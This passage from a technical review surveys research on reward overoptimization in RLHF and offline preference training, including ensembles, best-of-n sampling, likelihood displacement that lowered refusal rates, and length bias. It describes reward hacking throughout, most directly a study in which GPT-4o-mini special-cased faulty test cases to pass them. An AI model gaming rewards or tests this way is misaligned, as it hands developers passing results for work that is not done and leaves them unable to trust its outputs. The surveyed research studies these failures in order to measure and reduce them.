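- With a KL budget of K, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a limit of σ√(2K).
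- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of them suit any given prompt. Picking the best of these gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller limit applies, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that the law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. However, their theory gives an upper bound on a policy's gain, and this bound levels off instead of falling. The theory also treats rewards as independent, so comparisons provide no information about similar responses. It therefore omits the extrapolation that Gao and colleagues say causes the fall.

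### What the overoptimized policies wrote

Gao and colleagues give best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about tornadoes and debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

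Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall in gold-model score with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model 7 billion. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to approximate the rate at which human raters disagree. After PPO against a single proxy, the policy answered a question about the airport nearest to Seattle with a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Best-of-n sampling gave shorter answers, because it only selects from what the original policy writes, but one answer mentioned an irrelevant flight from San Francisco.

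Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give the most systematic account in *Helping or Herding?*. They used PPO to train policies on dialogue and Reddit summarization with rewards based on human preferences, and on news summarization with rewards for consistency with the article. They then looked for behaviors that distinguished the trained policies from both the starting policies and the preference data.

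| Behaviour | In the training data | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in an assistant's answers | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | About 50% of answers |
| Length of Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | About doubled |
| Copying from the Reddit post | Slightly more in preferred summaries | About doubled |
| Numbers in news summaries | No preference pairs; the scorer learned from labels of logical consistency | Fell rapidly, along with length |

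The model already used copying as an exploit before training, and training made it copy more. Length followed the same pattern. The summaries also lost numbers, because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error.

Lists are harder to classify. The preference data contained them but didn't favour them overall. Raters may have preferred lists for some prompts and disliked them for others, which the overall rates would hide. Or the reward models may have learned to reward some feature that lists happen to have. In either case, counting lists in the preferred and rejected answers would not have predicted that half of all answers would become lists.

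### Ensembles of reward models

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, an exploit that works on one may not work on the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

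In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither taking the lowest score nor penalizing variance led to overoptimization, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Under PPO, taking the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 and lost much of its gain. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also replicated the rise and fall under PPO. It reduced the problem with a less resource-intensive ensemble, a single reward model with three output layers.

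Eisenstein and colleagues asked how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The largest models had similar accuracy on held-out Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 26% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed, and 43% if they shared a pretraining seed.

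Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to which exploits a reward model is open to. In one of Coste and colleagues' comparisons, optimizing against the proxy with the highest validation loss didn't cause overoptimization, while optimizing against some proxies with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss are equally robust, but their proxies differed in size and data, not only in random seed.

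Combining scores also requires a shared zero point. Preference data don't determine the constant added to each member's scores, so the lowest of five scores might simply come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

A larger reward model trained on the same data scored the trained policies. In best-of-64 sampling of Reddit summaries, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy 90% of the time. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3% of the time, and single models won 85.3%.

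Under PPO, ensembles reduced the fall in true reward but didn't always prevent it. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, lowering the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.025 cut the evaluator's score from 1.43 to −0.35 for single models. For an ensemble that averaged five models with different pretraining, the score rose from 1.51 to 1.75 at a weight of 0.05, then fell to 1.22 at 0.025.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

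All the behaviours in the table of trained policies persisted under ensembles because all five members scored them highly. Suppose each member's score is the true reward plus a shared error c and an independent error with standard deviation s. Averaging five members cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.45s but leaves c unchanged. An optimizer can therefore still exploit c even when it can no longer exploit errors specific to one member.

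Cautious rules only penalize disagreement between reward models, so they don't help much either. For example, five reward models trained on summaries of 30 to 40 words might add between 0.8 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. For a summary 40 words longer than any in the data, they would add 3.2, 3.6, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8 points. Taking the lowest score would still add 3.2 points for the padding, and taking the average minus half the variance would add 3.84. Both rules would score the padded summary higher even if the extra words were worthless.

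Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Disagreement among ensemble members is a good sign of uncertainty about close comparisons near the training data, but far from the data all the members can err in the same direction. Using different pretraining seeds helps because the members start with different features. But members trained on the same comparisons still learn the same raters' preferences, so ensembles work poorly against inherited exploits.

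Their conclusion is less optimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, who found that caution practically eliminated overoptimization. The experiments differ in that Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to label the data and to judge the outcome, so a weakness that the gold model shared with its proxies never counted as an error. Their cautious policies wrote tidier answers about Seattle, but gave the distance to the same airport as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles.

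### Choosing among samples

Suppose a response's true reward equals its rank by proxy score, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that the top 1% are exploits and have a true reward of 0. Best-of-n sampling picks an exploit whenever at least one is among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The average true reward of the chosen response is n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n+1), which is 0.49 for one draw, 0.81 for ten, 0.36 for a hundred and less than 0.01 for 500.

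In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly broad assumptions that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. They call reward hacking inevitable for such methods, but their theorem also allows the true reward to rise steadily, which happens when the highest proxy scores still go to good responses. A single turning point makes it easy to search for the best n, as their algorithm HedgeTune does. But HedgeTune needs true rewards for a sample of responses, which are expensive to collect outside an experiment.

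Best-of-n sampling can't reach every exploit that reinforcement learning can. It returns any given response with at most n times the probability the original policy gave it, so an exploit with a starting probability of 10⁻⁸ appears in at most 0.06% of answers at n = 60,000. PPO has no such ceiling, because reinforcing one response can also raise the probability of related ones. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n sampling as searching very locally around the initial policy. It can expose a reward model's errors on responses the policy already gives occasionally, but it is poorly suited to finding exploits that emerge only during training.

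Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) used correctness as the true reward, so they needed no gold model. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. The reward model gave higher scores to elaborate solutions whether or not they were right. For one problem, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was a long, orderly calculation that mixed up two people's laundry.

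Their remedy, called caution, is a form of pessimism applied to each response. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary answers, so the network predicts poorly on unusual ones. Caution then subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the reward model's score. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

On harder reasoning questions from BigBench-Hard, using the reward model alone to choose answers reduced accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7%. With the caution penalty, final accuracy was 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model's score lowered accuracy even with the penalty. Part of caution's advantage probably comes from formatting, because the policy's ordinary answers mostly end in the format the test requires and unusual answers often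 do not.

In their 2025 and 2026 experiments, Aouad, Khalaf, Yu and their colleagues selected or reweighted responses without training a policy. Lyu and colleagues used reinforcement learning against a live language-model judge in 2026, but they planted the exploits in the training data. The evidence on which exploits emerge without planting, when reinforcement learning optimizes against a learned reward model, therefore comes mainly from the smaller models of 2022 and 2023.

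### What a falling gold score leaves open

The gold-reward design makes it easy to plot a whole curve, repeat the experiment with one change and compare the results at equal KL divergence. These comparisons are most reliable within a single method. In Gao and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods gave much more similar curves, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

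The way KL is estimated can also distort comparisons. For PPO, Coste and colleagues used half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is close to the KL divergence only when the policies are similar. If every response the trained policy gave were e¹⁰ times as likely as under the initial policy, the KL divergence would be 10 and their estimate would be 50.

The gold model also makes mistakes. In the riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was a definition of a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. An optimizer that learned to give such answers would appear to be improving. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

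Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking under PPO than the evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models. That evaluator shared some of the reward models' errors, so it underestimated the reward hacking.

A falling true-reward curve doesn't show which behaviour caused the fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the gap between proxy and true reward to verbosity, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning, and cites Gao and colleagues' curves for how fast it grows. But those curves plot average scores, so the same curve could come from a policy that exaggerates its raters' preference for long answers or from one that has found a high-scoring sentence that no rater ever saw.

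Eisenstein and colleagues compared trained policies with the preference data, which helps show which exploits were inherited from the data and which the policy discovered. A stronger test would remove every example of a pattern from the data, retrain the reward model and see whether the policy still learns it. Training offline on the same preference comparisons is another check, because an exploit that also appears there can't depend on the policy sampling its own responses.

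## Experiments: overoptimization when the data never change

A policy trained offline can't discover exploits by trial and error, but it can still overoptimize. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the quality of summarizers trained offline rose and then fell, much as quality did when Gao and colleagues optimized against a reward model.

### Sixty-three runs on one dataset

Rafailov and colleagues trained one policy for every combination of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), three sizes of the open Pythia models (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven KL weights. They first fine-tuned each model on Reddit summaries with supervised learning, then trained it for a single pass over about 92,000 comparisons. At four checkpoints during that pass and again at the end, they had the policy summarize 256 held-out posts and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each summary was better than the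 one in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most runs with a small KL weight did best within the first 25% of the epoch. After that, their win rates fell while their KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 comparisons, or 180 steps at the batch size of 128. The learning rate took 150 steps to warm up, so these runs peaked at most about 30 steps after it reached its full value. No comparison had come up twice by then, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

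IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC and ended at a lower KL divergence for the same KL weight. This fits Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument for a fixed target margin. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. In Gao and colleagues' runs, overoptimization depended on the size of the reward model but barely on the size of the policy. The two findings could be consistent, because a DPO policy is its own reward model.

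Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to the win rates. It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form that describes best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which of the two laws offline training follows.

Each setting had only one run, and a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small dip in one curve means little. The evidence comes from the pattern across many runs, which also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 2B when trained on dialogue data with DPO and SLiC.

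### Optimism without sampling

Why would a small KL weight be dangerous when the policy never samples? Rafailov and colleagues answer by spreading the implicit reward over the tokens of a response. Each partial response then has a value that depends on all the ways it could continue:

value = β · log( sum over continuations of π_ref(continuation) · exp(reward of continuation / β) )

The value of a partial response approaches the average reward under the reference policy when β is very large, and the reward of the best continuation when β is very small. Suppose continuations with a total probability of 99% under the reference policy have reward 0, and the model wrongly assigns a reward of 1 to an unseen continuation with the remaining 1%. The value of the partial response is 0.03 at β = 0.5, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.77 at β = 0.05. With a small KL weight, one error about a rare continuation can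 make the tokens leading to it look good.

Training draws no samples, but the sum includes continuations that nobody compared, and nothing in the dataset corrects their rewards. Offline reinforcement learning has long had this problem.

### Good scores on the comparisons, poor summaries

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues computed this accuracy for the implicit reward of every policy. With DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. With IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better.

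The accuracy depends on how the policy scores responses in the dataset, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy writes. Extrapolation error affects the win rate but can leave the accuracy unchanged. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons may therefore pick one well past the peak win rate. Finding the peak requires sampling from the policy and judging the samples, which is some of the work that offline training avoids.

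### A tree with 27 sequences

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to track every one. At each of three steps, a policy chooses action 0, 1 or 2, which makes 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of these sequences: 0-0-0, 1-1-0 and 2-2-2. Then they trained it on a single comparison, which preferred 1-1-0 to 0-0-0, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at KL weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

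If every sequence had its own logit, training on this comparison would move probability from 0-0-0 to 1-1-0 and change little else. The network instead moved a substantial share of the probability onto a few sequences outside the preference data, while the probability of the compared sequences fell. With DPO, the preferred sequence sometimes kept much of its probability, but repeated runs gave quite different results. One would expect such variation from a loss with many minima, as in the null-space argument.

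Both compared sequences end in action 0, so the update raises that action's probability at the end of one path and lowers it at the end of the other. A network that represents the two positions similarly can't do both cleanly. The researchers used a single comparison to exaggerate the scarcity of real preference data. They also note that the model may need to move some probability onto unseen sequences, since the best response may be one that nobody compared.

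### Why the preferred response becomes less likely

During DPO training, the preferred responses often become less likely along with the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this is normal if the model was first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. The reference policy then roughly matches their distribution, so the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is close to its average over the reference policy's own responses, which is −KL(π_ref ‖ π). That quantity is zero at the start of training, when π = π_ref, and negative for every other policy.

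The average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even when the policy improves. Suppose the preferred responses to a prompt are split evenly between two answers, and the reference policy gives each one 50% of the time. If training correctly learns that the first answer is better and raises it to 75%, the second drops to 25%, and the average of log(π/π_ref) over the preferred responses is 0.5 · log 1.5 + 0.5 · log 0.5, or −0.14.

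When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this fall in likelihood, win rates again rose and then declined. So you can't tell from a falling likelihood whether the model is improving or getting worse.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall "likelihood displacement" and ask where the lost probability goes. They describe the displacement as benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and as catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, a model answers with a single token whether it agrees with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drops in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

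| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", and several of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
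| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The displacement was harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. The same happened with IPO and with models that had skipped the supervised stage, so the explanation by Rafailov and colleagues can't be complete.

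### How preferring No to Never can produce Yes

A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. A gradient step on a comparison moves the context vector toward the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. This also changes every other token's logit, by an amount that depends on the inner product of its vector with the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors.

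In a made-up one-dimensional example, the token vectors are numbers on a scale of agreement, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never pushes the context toward agreement, because the difference between their vectors is −1 − (−2) = +1. An update of size 2 changes the logits of No, Never and Yes by −2, −4 and +2. If the model starts at 85% No, 10% Never and 5% Yes, it ends at 24% No, 0.4% Never and 76% Yes. The loss improves because No is now about 63 times as likely as Never, up from 8.5 times. Training the model to prefer No to Yes would instead push the context toward disagreement and move some probability to Never, which is benign.

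Razin and colleagues prove that the same geometry applies to real token vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. The preferred token loses more probability when its vector is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

For longer responses, the context vectors also matter. Razin and colleagues sum the model's context vectors over all positions in the preferred response and do the same for the rejected one. Their similarity score, CHES, is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES and trained separate copies of a model on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained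 probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the loss.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained them to refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

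More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so the models were mostly trained to prefer one refusal over another, much as in the comparison of No with Never. Razin and colleagues then trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases. The first group contains no harmful answers for a model to copy, so the drop there must come from extrapolation error. The second result is more ambiguous because every preferred response complies with an unsafe request.

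The models wrote the pairs themselves, so sampling from the starting policy doesn't prevent this failure. The failure depended on how similar the two responses in a pair were. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more pairs the refusal rates dropped again. Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates by less. Training on a more varied, human-labelled set of responses from other models caused no displacement.

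Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. It is more dangerous when only one narrow kind of response is acceptable and the alternatives are harmful. A developer can't use the likelihood of the preferred response to tell the two cases apart and has to look at what the trained policy writes.

### From a small length gap to long answers

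Unlike a drop in refusals, longer answers can be traced to the labels. In the dialogue data that Park and colleagues used, the average length was 79.6 for preferred responses and 75.7 for rejected ones, a gap of 5%. DPO still roughly doubled the length of the answers, as it did for the Reddit summaries.

We can roughly calculate how much of this the labels alone could cause. Suppose the reward rises by a fixed amount s per unit of length, and lengths follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, in the dataset and under the reference policy. For small s, the preferred response is longer than the rejected one by about s · σ² on average. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(s · length / β), which shifts the average length by s · σ² / β. So the policy's average length increases by about the length gap in the data divided by β.

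The length gap in the summaries is 2.7, and their average length is about 36.5. The formula gives an average of about 42 at β = 0.5, 64 at β = 0.1 and 91 at β = 0.05, the three values that Park and colleagues used. An 8% gap can therefore double the length of the summaries without any misreading of the labels, because a small KL weight amplifies whatever raises the reward. But the calculation assumes that the reward keeps rising at lengths the dataset hardly contains. The standard deviation is about 13.6, so an average of 64 is two standard deviations above the dataset's average. The bias towards longer summaries comes from the data, but its continuation at such lengths is extrapolated.

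Park and colleagues tested for this directly by scoring two sets of answers with the implicit reward. Length had little or no relationship with the score among the answers in the dataset, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the score among the policy's own samples. They conclude that the length problem in DPO, like the one in reinforcement learning, arises outside the training distribution.

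The share of reward variance explained by length depends on how much the lengths vary, so this measurement doesn't settle whether the reward behaves differently outside the data. If the reward rose with length at the same rate everywhere, but the lengths of the policy's samples had four times the standard deviation, length would contribute 16 times as much variance among them. Comparing the slopes (the extra reward per unit of length) would show whether the reward behaves differently outside the data or the lengths there just vary more.

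Their remedy is to subtract α per token from the reward before deriving DPO, which adds α · (length of preferred − length of rejected) to the implicit reward difference in the loss. At α = 0.05, this term is 1 when the preferred summary is 20 tokens longer, so the initial weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The weight rises to 0.73 when the preferred summary is 20 tokens shorter. With this change, answers stayed close in length to the fine-tuned model's, and win rates at matched lengths rose by up to 15 to 20 points in some settings.

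The penalty also changed how training progressed on the dialogue data. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first 10% of the epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, and afterwards only length and KL divergence increased. The penalized run kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO peaks early because it quickly exploits the GPT-4 judge's preference for longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features.

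Rafailov and colleagues applied the same length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter summarizer, and it still overoptimized, perhaps more than before, so length isn't the only problem. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and that at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was smaller. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget learns simple features first.

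The DPO loss itself may also favour longer responses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and the variant it proposes shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance. The similarity score of Razin and colleagues suggests one possible mechanism. Inner products between a model's context vectors are almost always positive, so a pair scores higher when the rejected response is longer. DPO would then tend to raise the probability of preferred responses that are longer than the rejected ones and lower the probability of those that are shorter. This could lengthen a policy's answers even if short and long responses were preferred equally often, though that is a conjecture.

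### The same bias in reward models

Reward models also learn to prefer length from fixed comparisons, before any reinforcement learning. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Long Way to Go* with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, in which technical answers were ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, in which a model was instructed to write better and worse replies.

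Singhal and colleagues first trained policies with PPO and measured how much of the reward gain remained when they compared only answers of similar length. The share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then replaced the learned reward with one that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. In simulated comparisons against the fine-tuned model, these length-only policies won 56% on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while policies trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. The language models that acted as annotators may themselves favor longer answers. Still, picking the longest of eight samples did worse than the length-only policies on WebGPT and RLCD, although its answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty forced the length-only policies to become more descriptive instead of repetitive.

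To find the source of the bias, they balanced the comparisons so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, then trained new reward models.

| Dataset | Correlation between reward and length | After balancing | Accuracy on held-out pairs | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

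On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation with length disappeared, strong evidence that the reward models had learned it from the labels. The WebGPT model was then hardly better than chance, so most of its ability to predict the raters' preferences had come from length. On RLCD, the correlation was almost unchanged, so the bias there must have a source other than longer responses winning more often, perhaps features that tend to accompany length.

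### Hacks learned from honest answers

If balanced labels can leave a bias in place, entirely correct labels might not be safe either. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment involved no comparisons or implicit reward, so it is only indirect evidence about preference optimization, but it does show that a fixed dataset can teach a model more than the outcomes used to select the data.

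The task was to write short programs, with test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. A model could pass every test only by writing special code for the faulty one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even at the price of special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten responses per problem, selected ones that did not hack, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of a judge model and manual checks. This left 146 honest solutions.
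3. They deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Fine-tuning on the same solutions with the instruction left in place made the model hack less.

The effect probably came from the written reasoning that accompanied the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. This attention to the tests became part of the model's ordinary behaviour when no instruction explained it. Some of the transfer may also depend on hidden similarities between a model and its own outputs, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with other OpenAI models. Hacking rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked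 a lot to begin with, but remained higher than after training with the instruction.

A commenter proposed training on the solutions without their reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would test more directly whether the reasoning is responsible. The experiment covers one type of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Azarbal has since worked on the reverse procedure, which generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and trains on them under prompts that tolerate it.

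These hacks don't fit neatly into either category. The model didn't copy a hack, because no example contained one, but the examples contained the reasoning that leads to hacks. The same could happen with a preference dataset whose labellers look only at the final answers. If the reasoning is equally suspicious in both responses of a pair, the comparison gives the model no signal to drop it.

### Telling inherited exploits from extrapolation error

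Removing a pattern from the data and retraining is as useful a test offline as it is for reward models. Balancing the labels removed the length bias on WebGPT, which points to inheritance. Compliance with unsafe requests rose even when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, which points to extrapolation. Repeating a run with a different random seed also helps tell the two apart. An inherited exploit should recur because the labels are the same, whereas extrapolation can shift probability to different places, as it did in the toy tree.

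None of these offline experiments plants a bias of known size in the preference labels. Lyu and colleagues came closest by planting exploits in fine-tuning examples, but they then trained the policy online. An offline version could use a gold model to label the summaries, with a small bonus added to its score for each token. If the policy inherits only this bonus, the calculation above predicts that the average length should rise by the gap in the data divided by β, and that doubling the bonus should roughly double the rise. Any difference from that prediction would measure what the loss and the model's generalization contribute.

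The same design could isolate extrapolation if the gold model penalized every summary longer than 60 tokens and the first dataset contained none over that length. If the policy wrote longer summaries anyway, the experimenter could add a thousand comparisons in which the overlong summary loses, and train again. If summaries then stopped growing at about 60 tokens, the missing data had caused the excess length. If they kept growing, the cause would have to be in the loss or in how the model represents length.

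## Experiments: offline and online training compared on the same preferences

Policies trained online exploit their reward models, while policies trained offline move probability onto responses that nobody compared. The experiments behind these findings used different losses, models and judges, so they don't show which kind of training fails sooner. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained policies both ways on the same preferences with the same loss, and compared them at equal KL divergence.

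### One loss, two sources of responses

They adapted the gold-model design to four public datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, a similar set on harmlessness, and votes from Chat Arena, where people compare two chatbots side by side. An 11-billion-parameter gold model, trained on the original raters' judgments, relabelled every pair. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online arm used the labels to train a proxy model of the same size. At every step, it sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy and used the proxy to choose the better one.

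Both arms started from the same fine-tuned policy and minimized the IPO loss. At the paper's usual KL weight of 0.1, the version of the loss in its appendix is minimized when the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 150 times its starting value. The gold model measured each policy's quality by comparing its answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline, a policy trained online against the gold model itself.

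With both offline and online training, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At a given KL divergence, the online policies were generally better, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

Tang and colleagues tuned the offline arm more than the online arm. They pooled offline results from three learning rates, three KL weights, and runs of 4,000 and 20,000 steps. For the online arm, they used one setting, which earlier work had tuned on the summaries, and trained for 4,000 steps. A lack of tuning or training time is therefore unlikely to explain the offline arm's lower peak.

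### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations. The first was data coverage: online training might do better because it uses more diverse responses, written by a policy that keeps changing. To test this, they saved everything an online run had trained on, about 128,000 pairs with the proxy's labels, and trained a second policy on these pairs in the original order. This reproduced the online run almost exactly, because the second policy received the same updates in the same sequence. Losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply.

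Tang and colleagues then shuffled the record of the online run and trained on it offline, with several learning rates and KL weights. The shuffled data contained the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, so they were equally diverse. But the shuffled runs did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where they came close to the online results. Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone can't explain the gap and that the order of the data matters, because it keeps each batch close to the current policy's outputs. Performance dropped only when they shuffled heavily.

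The second explanation was that the offline data contain poor responses. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with a finished online policy, labelled them with the gold model and trained offline on them for 20,000 steps. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the one it started from, although its training data came from a far better policy. They also tried pairing responses from an early online policy with responses from either the starting policy or a late online policy. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because they had fine-tuned the starting policy on the responses in it.

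Third, the proxy might be better than an offline policy at telling good responses from bad ones. Proxies did reach 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the implicit reward of offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with the win rate, as Rafailov and colleagues had also found, and the online policies wrote better answers even though they ranked the dataset's pairs no better than chance. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell in every arm, and it fell most offline.

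The fourth explanation was the loss. IPO lowers the probability of the losing response as well as raising the winner's, and this might work badly on fixed data. Tang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that only raises the probability of the winner in each pair. The gap remained on most tasks, but on Chat Arena offline training did about as well as online training, and slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, the shuffled runs roughly matched the online ones, which fits the diversity explanation better.

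Fifth, larger policies might not need fresh samples. With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same proxy, the shuffled runs closed much of the gap with online training on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training closed the gap much more slowly. The larger models trained for fewer steps on smaller batches to save compute, so this trend is less certain than the other results.

### Two meanings of coverage

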